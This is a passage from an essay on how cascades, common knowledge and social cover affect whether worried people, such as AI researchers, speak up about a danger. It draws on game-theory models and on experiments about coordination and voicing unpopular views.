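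The effect can be calculated for a technology, again with made-up numbers. Suppose a field has 20 moderate researchers, each with a 20% chance of speaking out if the technology is seriously dangerous and a 5% chance if it is not, independently of the others. An onlooker would then expect four to speak if the danger is real and one if it isn't. If *k* of them speak, she should multiply her odds of serious danger by

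4ᵏ × (0.80 ÷ 0.95)²⁰⁻ᵏ.

An observer learns from both the people who speak up and those who stay silent. If she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of serious danger, hearing two people speak up should lower her estimate to about 7%, because she would have expected more people to do so if the danger were real. Three speakers should raise it to about 28%, and four to about 65%. Ten veteran campaigners who would have spoken whether or not the danger was real shouldn't change her estimate at all.

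This is a reason to take more notice of a warning from a researcher known for dismissing such fears than of another from Yudkowsky, who has been issuing warnings for years. It also means a large protest can set a movement back if people expected a larger one. Organisers who promise 5,000 signatures and collect 3,000 might have done better to promise 1,000.

*What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), a blog post by Tom Slee, lists what early protesters can reveal: how widespread the discontent is, what the state is like, and what other individuals have been through. An engineer who speaks out might similarly show her colleagues that they are not alone, that the company does not sack people for speaking, or that something alarming happened in a project they had not seen. These effects are hard to separate in Leipzig, where a growing crowd gave people better information about the regime but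 also made marching safer. The growing turnout therefore fits Granovetter's and Kuran's models as well as Lohmann's.

### How a cascade can spread a mistake

Learning from others works badly when people can see what others do but not why. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed this with a model of people in a queue who each choose whether to adopt something. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for a person to copy those ahead of her regardless of her own evidence.

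Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to endorse a warning that is as likely to be right as wrong. Each has private evidence that points to the correct answer 75% of the time, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

The first researcher follows her own evidence, so everyone can work out what it was. The second makes the same choice if his evidence agrees with hers, and tosses a coin if it conflicts, because the two cancel out. Suppose both endorse the warning, but the third researcher's evidence points against it. The first endorsement cancels out her evidence, and the second gives her a further reason to endorse the warning, since it may have rested on evidence and not on a coin toss. She should therefore endorse it too. But she would have done so whatever her evidence was, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her decision, and he and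 everyone after him are in the same position as she was.

With evidence of this quality, researchers in a long queue settle on the right answer about 81% of the time and the wrong one about 19% of the time. A researcher working alone would be right 75% of the time, so hundreds of researchers do only slightly better than one. If they had all shared their evidence, they would almost certainly have got it right. Nobody in the queue has to be foolish or afraid for this to happen, and the same kind of cascade can keep a group calm.

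Having the best-informed person go first can be even worse. In the simplest version of the model, everybody copies her, so a thousand endorsements reflect only one person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that later people do better if the first person is slightly less well informed than they are, because the second person then uses his own judgement.

These cascades are fragile, though. However many people have joined, they are relying on the evidence of about two, so a public announcement slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough to make the next person rely on her own. In a queue of 1,000 people, an average of ten public announcements, each as good as one person's private evidence, raises the chance of being in the right cascade at the end from 81% to 98%. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a New Mexico village may be a real case. A new hybrid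 maize yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the new maize tasted worse.

### Availability cascades

Fear of disapproval can make a mistaken belief harder to correct. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) distinguishes informational cascades, in which people adopt a belief from others, from reputational ones, in which people endorse a view, or at least stop contradicting it, to win approval or avoid censure. As with silence in a group, an anonymous poll could expose only the reputational kind, because people in an informational cascade sincerely believe what they say.

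An availability cascade combines the two with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually starts with a striking event. Talking about the event makes it easier to recall, so the danger seems more likely. Some people repeat the claim because they now believe it, and others because doubting it has become awkward. Both groups add to the talk, which makes the danger seem even more likely.

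Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start such a cascade availability entrepreneurs. Companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise the most extravagant damages awards, and environmental groups point to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Kuran and Sunstein treat three scares as costly errors: Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste; Alar, a chemical used on apples; and the crash of TWA Flight 800. But they accept that these campaigns often do good by getting people to discuss problems that had festered for years, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades.

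A social fire alarm that makes it safe to voice a well-founded worry also makes it safe to voice a baseless one, and once enough people are worried, the doubters may keep quiet. The number of people warning about a technology is therefore weak evidence of danger unless we know how many of them reached their view independently.

Kuran and Sunstein want to protect civil servants from sudden public demands and give people an accessible scientific database of risks. The database would help most with familiar hazards such as food additives, whose harm scientists can often estimate. For a technology whose worst effects nobody has yet observed, it would mostly contain the opinions of experts, who may be in a cascade themselves.

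### What would count against these models?

Kuran's theory can explain almost anything afterwards, because it holds that tiny, invisible differences produce enormous effects. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, his examples of political surprises included the Arab Spring, Brexit, Trump's election, and the Russian and Iranian revolutions. These examples would be stronger evidence for the theory if someone had used it to say in advance where the next surprise was likely.

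The main obstacle is that researchers rarely measure thresholds before people act. Granovetter suggests inferring them from the order in which people acted, so the tenth person to join gets a threshold of nine. He admits this is tautological, since any sequence of events would fit. To avoid this, he proposes finding which characteristics go with low thresholds in some places and using them to predict what will happen elsewhere.

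David Dozier tested a threshold model in a 1977 dissertation, which Granovetter describes. He had records from 23 Korean villages showing the month each woman first used family planning, if she ever did. He worked out what predicted thresholds in 18 villages and used the results to forecast adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when the women's characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many forecasts almost exactly right. However, nobody could have measured some of those characteristics before the period he was forecasting, so his work is closer to a promising exercise than a real prediction.

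Granovetter also says his model would be pointless if most people had thresholds of 0% or 100%. When it starts to rain, people in a street put up their umbrellas within seconds of each other, but few of them are copying anyone. Similarly, a burst of warnings after an alarming product launch could come from researchers who are each reacting to the launch and not to the others. One way to check is to look at people who saw the launch but didn't know that anyone had spoken out. If they spoke out just as often, the cascade explanation would be wrong.

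The model would also fail if seeing others act made people less willing to act themselves. Someone who sees many others already speaking may decide she isn't needed, much like the bystanders who thought others could hear the seizure. An experiment with students in Hong Kong found this kind of effect on decisions to join a protest.

Kuran's account requires a gap between private and public views before the shift. If anonymous polls showed little concern beforehand and a sharp rise just as people began to speak, then people had changed their minds rather than hiding their concern until then. To test Lohmann's account, researchers could compare how onlookers react to two groups of speakers of the same size, one of moderates and one of habitual campaigners. If onlookers reacted equally to both, Lohmann would be wrong about what they learn from turnout.

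Informational cascades are easier to study because an experimenter can hand out the private evidence, but the results conflict. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, report that one well-known experiment confirmed the theory and a later one disagreed on crucial points. In their own larger version with 227 participants, fewer than 10% managed the deductions involved. People may still copy each other, but if they do it for cruder reasons, we can't rely on the theory's figures for how often they go wrong or how easily they change course.

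Experimenters can also control how many people move first. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* placed committed minorities in groups that had already settled on a convention. According to notes on the study, minorities of roughly 25% consistently overturned the convention, while smaller ones generally failed. Activists have cited this figure as the share of society they need to win over, but that goes well beyond the evidence, because the participants were trying to coordinate with each other and weren't risking their careers.

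A direct test on a worried profession would be cheap compared with most of this research. Researchers could ask people in confidence how concerned they are and how many colleagues would have to sign a public warning before they would sign one themselves. When a real letter later circulated, researchers could check whether people signed in roughly the order their answers implied.

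## Must everyone know that everyone has seen the signal?

The number of colleagues a researcher expects to join her depends partly on what she thinks they have seen. A public announcement can change that number even if everyone already knows its content. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked before a child says so. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains in Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip* that the onlookers learn from the child that everyone within earshot knows it too, and their deference turns to scorn.

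In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe applied this idea to ceremonies, arguing that public rituals create common knowledge. On this view, most people at a coronation already know who is king, but they see thousands of others watching and learn what those others will expect of them. According to *Beyond unison*, a paper on group music-making, Chwe holds that people who could settle on any of several arrangements need common knowledge to settle on one, and that private information is not enough, however accurate.

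De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, borrow another of his examples, an advertisement for a new technology standard. Few people want a standard that nobody else uses, and a prominent advertisement reassures each viewer that others have seen it.

### The risk of speaking alone

Suppose two researchers have seen an alarming demonstration, and each must decide, without consulting the other, whether to say publicly that it worries her. If both speak, each gains *b*, perhaps because their employer starts to take the problem seriously. If only one speaks, she pays a cost *c* in embarrassment or lost standing. Silence is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance, as one of them sees it, that the other will speak. Her expected gain from speaking is

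*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is zero or more when *p* ≥ *c*/(*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, she needs at least a 75% chance of company.

Now suppose that neither researcher is sure the other saw the demonstration. Each plans to speak only if she saw it. If a researcher who saw it thinks there is an 80% chance that the other did too, speaking gains her 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so she speaks as planned. At 70% she would lose 0.2 on average, so she keeps quiet. The other researcher reasons the same way, and neither speaks.

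The 80% signal makes speaking worthwhile only if each person expects the other to respond to it. If each thinks the other will stay silent no matter what she has seen, both will stay silent, even if they watched the demonstration together.

If *c* falls from 3 to 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%, and the 70% signal that failed before now yields an average gain of 0.4. Making a signal more public and making it safer to cite can therefore substitute for each other. The table shows the highest *c* at which a signal still works when *b* = 1.

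| Chance that the other person has seen the signal | Highest cost of speaking alone at which speaking is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Someone who risks only an awkward lunch can act on a rumour that half her colleagues have heard, but if her career is at risk, she needs to be almost sure that others will join her. Going from 90% to 99% sure then matters far more to her than going from 50% to 70%.

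Researchers may also not know how much their colleagues have to lose. If half of them stand to lose 3 and the other half, perhaps close to retirement, only ½, and nobody can tell who is who, the bolder half need at least a 33% chance that a colleague will speak too. When the chance that a colleague has seen the signal is below 67%, nobody speaks, because the chance that a colleague is bold and has also seen it is below 33%. Between 67% and 75%, the bold can speak but the cautious can't. From 75% upward, everyone can. As publicity gradually rose, the share of researchers willing to speak would stay flat for long stretches and jump twice.

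In a larger group, the answer depends on how many others must join a speaker for her to be safe. Take ten people, again with a bar of 75%, and suppose each of the other nine has an independent 80% chance of having seen the signal. If she needs all nine to join her, her chance of being safe is 0.8⁹, or 13%. If she needs only five, it is 98%, and it would still be 90% if each person's chance of having seen the signal fell to 70%. But colleagues who read the same newsletter will tend to have all seen a signal or all missed it, so nine of them offer little more safety than one.

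### Why "probably" can be enough

In this example, the chance stays at 80% however many levels of belief about each other we add. The 80% signal may look too weak because, if I am 80% sure that you saw it and 80% sure that you are sure about me, the probabilities seem to multiply to 64%, then 51%, and soon to almost nothing. Work by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet in 1989 explains why the chance doesn't shrink.

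Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, describes Monderer and Samet's idea of common *p*-belief. A person *p*-believes something if she gives it a probability of at least *p*. It is common *p*-belief between two people if both *p*-believe it, both *p*-believe that they both *p*-believe it, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet also found a way to check this without going through every layer. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*. Any *p*-evident event is common *p*-belief whenever it happens.

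Suppose both researchers in the speaking game have seen the demonstration. Each then thinks it at least 80% likely that both have seen it. Each also knows that the other will think so if the other has seen the demonstration, and is 80% sure that the other has. So each is 80% sure that the other is at least 80% sure, and the same reasoning applies at every further level. That both have seen the demonstration is therefore common 0.8-belief, which is above a threshold of 75%.

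Common knowledge is close to the special case in which *p* is 1. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes it as necessary for perfect coordination. With an 80% signal, coordination is imperfect because a researcher who speaks will be alone one time in five. She accepts that risk because the benefit of having others join her the other four times outweighs it.

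### The electronic mail game

People can exchange many messages and still fall short of this. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed it with a game in which only one of two players learns which situation they are in. In terms of the speaking game, one researcher finds out whether a danger is real. If it is, her computer emails her colleague's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each researcher can see how many messages their own computer has sent. Neither wants to warn of a danger that isn't there, and the bar for speaking is still 75%.

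If the colleague receives nothing, he assumes there is probably no danger and stays silent. If the first researcher's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (99% × 1% = 0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, so she sees at most a 49.75% chance that her colleague will speak, and she stays silent. If he has received her message but no reply to his confirmation, the same odds apply to whether his confirmation got lost. He knows she will stay silent if it did, so he stays silent too.

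The same argument applies at every step. After a hundred messages, each researcher knows of the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, yet neither will speak. However many messages they exchange, each sees at least a 50% chance that the last one did not arrive. In an example in Morris with the same structure, the event is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more.

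So a broadcast that misses one person in five can let people coordinate even when a chain of emails that loses one message in a hundred can't. A broadcast reaches both people in the same way, so neither has to wonder whether the other is waiting for a reply. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes Rubinstein's game by adding a mediator who informs both players in this way. They can then coordinate on the risky choice if messages fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's problem can persist when more than two players meet in public but never all at once. Researchers who discuss a danger at a series of small workshops might have the same problem, even if everyone attends several.

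A smaller penalty for speaking alone can also make coordination possible in the email game. If the penalty is only ½, a researcher needs just a 33% chance that the other will speak, and the 49.75% chance that the first message arrived is above that. The first researcher can speak as soon as she learns of the danger, and her colleague can speak as soon as he hears from her.

### How people behave in experiments

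Most people have never worked through an argument like Rubinstein's, so it doesn't settle how they behave. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested their behavior by pairing people as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to work with the other, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together paid more if conditions were good and both tried it. The researchers ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

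The experiment varied what players knew about each other's knowledge. With private knowledge, a player knew that working together would pay but not whether his partner knew. In one version of shared knowledge, he knew that his partner knew. In another, he also knew that his partner knew that he knew. For common knowledge, everyone heard the news over a loudspeaker.

Kyle Thomas gave rounded results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), and Pinker gave slightly different ones in a talk that the Association for Psychological Science described in *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

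| Knowledge | Tried to cooperate, according to Thomas | According to Pinker | Chance that both members of a pair would try, using Thomas's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | About 15% | About 10% | 2% |
| Shared | About 50% | Just under half | 25% |
| Common | About 85% | About 90% | 72% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes both members of a pair act independently and at the same rate. It suggests that the individual figures understate how much the loudspeaker helped, because an attempt succeeds only if both people make it.

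Shared knowledge moved players' behavior about halfway from where it was under private knowledge to where it was under common knowledge. Pinker's account puts both versions of shared knowledge at just under half, so an extra layer of "he knows that I know" seems to have added little. Players treated the loudspeaker as different in kind, but they also responded to signals that fell well short of common knowledge. This was an easy setting for common knowledge, though, because everyone agreed on what a good price for hot dogs meant and a baker with unsold buns would not have faced ridicule.

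Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, studied whether people notice when they lack common knowledge. They had 802 people play colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they prefer to meet in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. They are penalized heavily if they go to different places.

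A player who arrives at 8:50 does not know whether both are in time, because her colleague may have arrived at 9:00 and gone to the office. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but her colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and not know this. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so the only plan that never fails is for both always to go to the office.

Fewer than 4% of players later answered that no arrival time was safe. About half went to the canteen at 8:50, and about 90% did at 8:40. Two players who always chose the office with full confidence would each have kept $9.80 of a $10 bonus, but the 680 people who played online for money kept an average of $2.36.

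So one level of shared knowledge was enough for most players here, whereas only about half of Thomas's players acted on it. The payoffs may explain the difference. A baker who worked alone was safe whatever the butcher did, but a player who chose the office lost money if their colleague chose the canteen. Speaking up about a technology is more like the baker's choice, since people can usually stay silent without immediate harm to themselves. It would therefore be unwise to expect 90% of worried researchers to speak up merely because they know their colleagues have seen the same evidence.

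De Freitas and colleagues asked people to judge what characters knew about each other's thoughts. In their first study, 60 people read short stories, such as one about two neighbours who see a car crash. When the neighbours saw it together, readers were on average 88% certain that one of them was thinking about the crash, and still 73% certain of a thought with six layers of "she knows that I know". In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards and judged a thought with 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow. When the guards had seen a coffee spill in full view of each other, 89.5% agreed that the thought was justified. When each guard had seen it without seeing the other, 17.5% still agreed, though nothing in the cartoon supported it. Some people, then, will overestimate how public a signal is, and may speak up expecting support they don't get.

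Common knowledge can also make speaking alone more painful. In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, people sang Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to judges on a video link. They were much more embarrassed if they thought the judges knew that the singer could see the judges too. This may be why worried people often start with a hint or a joke. If the listener doesn't respond, both can pretend that nobody said anything. This keeps *c* low, but a hint that both can deny doesn't create common knowledge.

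### Too much weight on a public signal

A public signal can also mislead people who understand it. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modelled people who want to be right but also want to match one another. Each has private evidence, and all see one public signal. The signal helps each person guess both the truth and what the others will do, since they have seen it too, so she gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

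Suppose researchers are choosing how alarmed to sound, and each puts a quarter of the weight on being right and three quarters on matching the average colleague. Errors in their private evidence have a variance of 1, and the error in the public signal has a variance of 4. Someone who cared only about being right would give the signal a weight of one fifth, for an average squared error of 0.8. Once everyone has adjusted to everyone else, they give it a weight of one half, and the error is

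0.5² × 4 + 0.5² × 1 = 1.25.

Without the public signal, each would have relied on her own evidence, with an error of 1. Releasing the signal made them all less accurate, even though it contained real information.

With these preferences, the signal does more harm than good only if its variance is more than twice that of the private evidence. If its variance were 1, the same as the private evidence, people would still rely on it too heavily, giving it a weight of 0.8, but the error would fall to 0.68. The economist Lars Svensson objected in 2006 that public information is rarely so much worse than what people already know. His objection seems right for members of the public, who mostly have little evidence of their own about a new technology. It is less reassuring for specialists who have seen unpublished results and might understate or exaggerate what they know to stay close to a widely reported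 figure.

### Common knowledge of what?

Yudkowsky wrote that a fire alarm "promises us with certainty that we won't be embarrassed". Certainty requires common knowledge, but few people need certainty before they risk embarrassment. In the speaking game, a person who would lose three times as much by speaking alone as she would gain by speaking with others will accept up to a one in four chance of being alone. Yudkowsky's condition is close to correct only for people who would be ruined by speaking alone. The Oxford dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* goes further and argues that common knowledge is not at all important in explaining social behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 50% and 85% in the butcher and baker experiments.

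Grace argues that caution should become somewhat less embarrassing as others become somewhat more likely to understand it. She adds that common knowledge among as few as five people can help. The game supports both points, since a speaker needs company only from the people whose reactions she cares about. But her expected embarrassment can fall without her speaking up. If the embarrassment of speaking alone is set at 3, she stays silent whether her chance of company is 50% or 70%, so others see no change. All ten engineers likewise stayed silent after the first weak signal.

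Grace also questions what a fire alarm could make common knowledge. It can't be the existence of a fire, because there usually isn't one. She grants that an alarm could, in theory, make it common knowledge that there is a small risk. You might be more willing to leave if everyone knew that everyone put the risk of fire at 1% than if you put it at 5% but your friends might think you were running from a risk of 0.01%. But she doubts that people agree on what risk an alarm implies.

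Her question matters more for AI than for fires. Suppose 90% of researchers have seen a demonstration, but only 70% of those would take it as a reason to speak. The chance that a given colleague will speak is then at most 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, below the bar of 75%. If only 80% had seen an event but 95% of those took it as a reason to speak, the limit would be 76%, just above the bar. Yudkowsky's claim that every sign before AGI will be open to dispute is about the share of viewers who would take a sign as a reason to speak, and wider publicity alone won't raise that share.

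## Do people speak up when given evidence to cite or news that others agree?

A worried person is more likely to speak if she expects company or has less to lose by speaking alone. News that others share her worry might lead her to expect company. Evidence that she can cite might reduce *c*, her loss from speaking alone, and so lower the minimum chance of company she needs in order to speak, *c*/(*b* + *c*).

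Grace compares such evidence to a hypochondriac's pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen. The reading may only confirm what the hypochondriac already believed, but other people will take her more seriously because she didn't build the device herself.

Grace also thinks things other than evidence can provide social cover. Someone whose frail mother insists on going outside at the first sign of smoke can leave for her mother's sake. A host who puts the drinks outdoors during a pandemic gives nervous guests a reason to leave a crowded room. Grace offers these as predictions. Economists have since run experiments close to what she proposed, but on politics rather than technology.

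### Something to cite

An article that gives someone an excuse to speak may also change their mind, so it is hard to tell which effect made them speak. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same article and varying one word.

The researchers recruited American Twitter users, mostly Democrats, in 2021 and again in 2022. Participants read a Washington Post piece by a Princeton criminologist, who argued that putting more police on the streets reduces violent crime. The researchers then invited them to join a campaign against the movement to defund the police, a stance that can make a liberal look racially intolerant. Those who joined saw the article a second time and chose whether to let the researchers schedule a tweet from their account. Half were offered a tweet saying they had seen the article before joining the campaign,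 and half were offered one saying they had seen it after joining, both of which were true.

Of the 1,058 people who reached this stage, 55% agreed to the "after" tweet and 66% to the "before" tweet. The difference is 11 points, with a margin of error running from about 5 to 17. At the central estimate, about a quarter of those who would have refused the "after" tweet would agree to the "before" tweet. Persuasion can't explain the gap, because everyone had read the article and both tweets linked to it.

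Both groups therefore had something to cite, but only the "before" group could imply that the article was their reason for joining. This suggests a refinement of Grace's proposal. "Have you seen GPT-3 though?" should give the most cover to someone whose listeners can believe that GPT-3 changed her mind. It would give less cover to a researcher who has been issuing warnings for ten years than to a colleague who had never raised the subject.

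Bursztyn and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which a person speaks if

*β*(*w* + *t*) > *γ*(*t̂* − *t̄*).

The left side is the satisfaction of speaking her mind. It depends on how much good she thinks the change would do (*w*) and on her personal leaning towards it (*t*). The right side is the social penalty. Her audience infers her leaning (*t̂*) from the fact that she speaks, and the penalty depends on how far this exceeds the average (*t̄*). The weights *β* and *γ* measure how much she cares about each. Evidence can encourage her to speak by raising *w* (persuasion) or by lowering *t̂* (social cover).

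Suppose a field has ten habitual alarmists and many moderately worried people, and listeners think badly only of the alarmists. If all ten alarmists and five moderates speak, two in three speakers are alarmists. If a respected report then prompts 15 more moderates to speak, only one in three is. Speaking now does less damage to a person's reputation, because listeners have less reason to take her for an alarmist, so still more moderates can join. A warning also reveals less about the speaker, since it no longer shows that she is unusually worried.

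A few checks support this reading of the tweet experiment. To test whether people had just found the "after" wording odd, the researchers repeated the design with tweets about saving the Amazon rainforest and abolishing daylight saving time. Only about a fifth of people who supported those causes expected a serious backlash for saying so, and the wording made no clear difference to either tweet. Participants also didn't expect the "before" tweet to persuade many more of their followers.

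The audience's reactions also fit this pattern. The researchers showed 1,040 other Democrats and independents one of the tweets and asked whether its sender had agreed to a donation to the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation. In the group shown the "before" tweet, 35% thought so, compared with 27% in the "after" group. Participants could also deny the sender a $1 bonus, at no cost to themselves. About 40% of the "before" group and about 47% of the "after" group did so, which suggests that social cover reduced the punishment but left most of it in place.

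The effect was larger among conservatives. Their tweet backed the immediate deportation of all illegal immigrants from Mexico, and they could cite a clip of the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson talking about immigrant crime. Being able to cite the clip raised the share who agreed to post the tweet from 47% to about 64%.

A source's standing seems to matter too. In another experiment, 1,017 people said whether they would post the tweet about the police. Cover raised the share who would from 57% to 67% when the tweet mentioned the Princeton professor and strong scientific evidence, but only to 62% when it left those details out. The sample was too small to show that the details made cover work better. Bursztyn and colleagues add that an obscure source could backfire if only people with extreme views are likely to have seen it. By that reasoning, a newspaper report that anyone might have read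 would give a worried engineer better cover than a post on a forum for people who fear AI.

They also found hints that cover helped most among people who thought that between 30% and 70% of their followers supported defunding the police. People with friendlier followers may have needed no excuse, and people with more hostile ones may have expected punishment whatever they cited. If this pattern is real, partial signals would have their largest effect in a profession that is divided over a danger, and little effect where nearly everyone dismisses it.

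The most useful comparison for Grace's view is between giving people cover to speak and persuading them. In a separate test, reading the same article shifted people's private attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from chance. Having the article to cite raised willingness to tweet by 0.25. The two outcomes are not strictly comparable, but they fit her view that evidence can free people to speak while barely changing what they think.

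### News of an election

Learning what others think can also give people the courage to speak up, even if it tells them nothing about the issue itself. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) tested this using the 2016 American presidential election, in which Hillary Clinton won the county that contains Pittsburgh but Donald Trump won the wider metropolitan area.

In 2018 the researchers recruited 1,600 people from the area and told each of them one of these two facts. They then offered a small cash bonus to anyone who authorised a donation to a strongly anti-immigration group. They promised half the participants that their decision would stay anonymous. They told the other half that their "individual donation decision" would appear on a website open to the other local participants, and hinted that their names might appear too.

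| What participants learned | Donated when promised anonymity | Donated when they expected others to see |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

The news made no difference to what people did in private, so it doesn't seem to have changed how they felt about immigration. But it removed the gap between private and public behaviour. The researchers also asked participants to guess what percentage of Pittsburgh voters would agree with an anti-immigration statement. The average guess was 43% among those who had read about Clinton's win and 50% among those who had read about Trump's. This question came after the donation, so some people may have raised their guesses to justify what they had just done.

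This design alone can't show whether Trump's win removed a stigma or Clinton's win created one. An earlier online experiment that the researchers ran in the weeks around the 2016 election suggests that Trump's win removed one. Before the vote, people were less likely to donate if they expected a surveyor to know. That difference disappeared among people told about Trump's popularity, and it disappeared more generally after he won.

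This is close to a pure case of a social fire alarm, because an election result contains no evidence about immigration. Yet someone who saw only the public donations would have thought xenophobia had risen by more than half.

People also seem to face less disapproval for expressing a view that is popular where they live. In a follow-up, 1,830 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and an earlier participant who had made the donation. They gave him more if he had donated publicly in an area that they believed Trump had won. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the donation was weaker evidence of his real views because he might have been giving in to his neighbours.

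### Correcting a mistake about other people

People learn something new about their neighbours from an election. In other cases, they already hold a settled but mistaken belief about their neighbours' opinions. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) is the clearest test of what happens when someone corrects such a belief.

The researchers brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 people from the same part of the city. A typical participant knew about half the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a financial incentive to be accurate. About three quarters guessed too low.

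Half the men learned the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and registering his wife with a job-matching service. Of the men who had not heard the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the figure for their neighbours.

When the researchers called back three to five months later, about 16% of men in the informed group said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men. About 6% said their wives had had an interview, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work.

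Women responded as well. A Saudi survey company was recruiting about 300 women to conduct interviews for a day, either by telephone from home or, for 20% more pay, in shopping malls. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. That raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up there from 15% to 26%.

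The men might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers gave part of their national sample a list of opinions and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal his view on any one opinion. They compared answers to lists with and without the item on women's work and estimated support at 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. The result may still depend on the question, because *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, which surveyed students at a Riyadh university, largely reproduced the underestimate but found markedly different patterns on questions about how a mother's job affects her family.

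Many of the men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and their guesses were much less accurate than those of men who discussed it often. Not talking may have led them to misjudge people they knew, which may in turn have discouraged them from talking. But this is a correlation, and men with more liberal friends might both talk more and guess higher.

Surveys on climate change have found similar mistakes on a larger scale. Sparkman and colleagues (2022) reported that Americans greatly underestimate public support for major climate policies. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in 125 countries and found that they underestimate how many others would give up part of their income to fight climate change. These surveys show that the error is common, but they don't show what would happen if someone corrected it.

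*Climate of Silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) looked more directly at whether the error keeps people quiet. People who were concerned about climate change said they were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly believed that others were unconcerned. This seemed to be because they expected to look less competent, not because they expected to be disliked. That fear is close to Grace's fear shame, and a respectable source ought to ease it. However, the study measured only what people said they would do.

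In the Saudi results, the correction affected only the men who had guessed too low. Similarly, publishing researchers' private views on a danger should encourage them to speak only if they have been underestimating one another's concern. It should do little if they have been guessing correctly, and it could make them quieter if they have been overestimating, perhaps because the most worried colleagues talk the most.

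### What participants actually did

Some of these experiments measured outcomes much closer to speaking up than others did. The table lists each experiment's main results and the outcome it measured.

| Experiment | Outcome | Without the help | With it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet about the police | Agreed to let researchers schedule it | 55% | 66% | A commitment to speak, never carried out |
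| Same tweet, without the professor's credentials | Said they would post it | 57% | 62% | Stated intention |
| Pittsburgh donation | Authorised it, expecting neighbours to see | 20% | 33% | Action that participants thought was public |
| Saudi husbands | Registered their wives with a job service | 23% | 32% | Action |
| Saudi husbands, months later | Said that their wives had applied for outside work | 6% | 16% | Reported action |
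| Saudi women | Turned up to work in a mall | 15% | 26% | Action, from company records |

Nobody in the tweet experiment spoke in public. The researchers told participants that the tweets would go out once the survey had reached every county in the United States, then deliberately recruited fewer people than there are counties. Some participants may have guessed that the tweets would never be posted. That would make both percentages too high, but it would not by itself create a difference between the two tweets. A bigger limitation is that the participants were probably bolder than most people, since they had all joined the campaign and given an unfamiliar app access to their accounts.

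The experiment with Saudi women provides a rough check on whether people follow through on their stated choices. The news raised the share who chose the malls by 15 percentage points and the share who turned up by 11, so most of the effect lasted until the day of the job. The job lasted only a day, though, and none of these experiments required anyone to contradict an employer or supervisor under their own name.

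### When news of others keeps people at home

In all these cases, learning that others agreed or would understand made people more willing to act. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in a study of Hong Kong's annual 1 July pro-democracy march.

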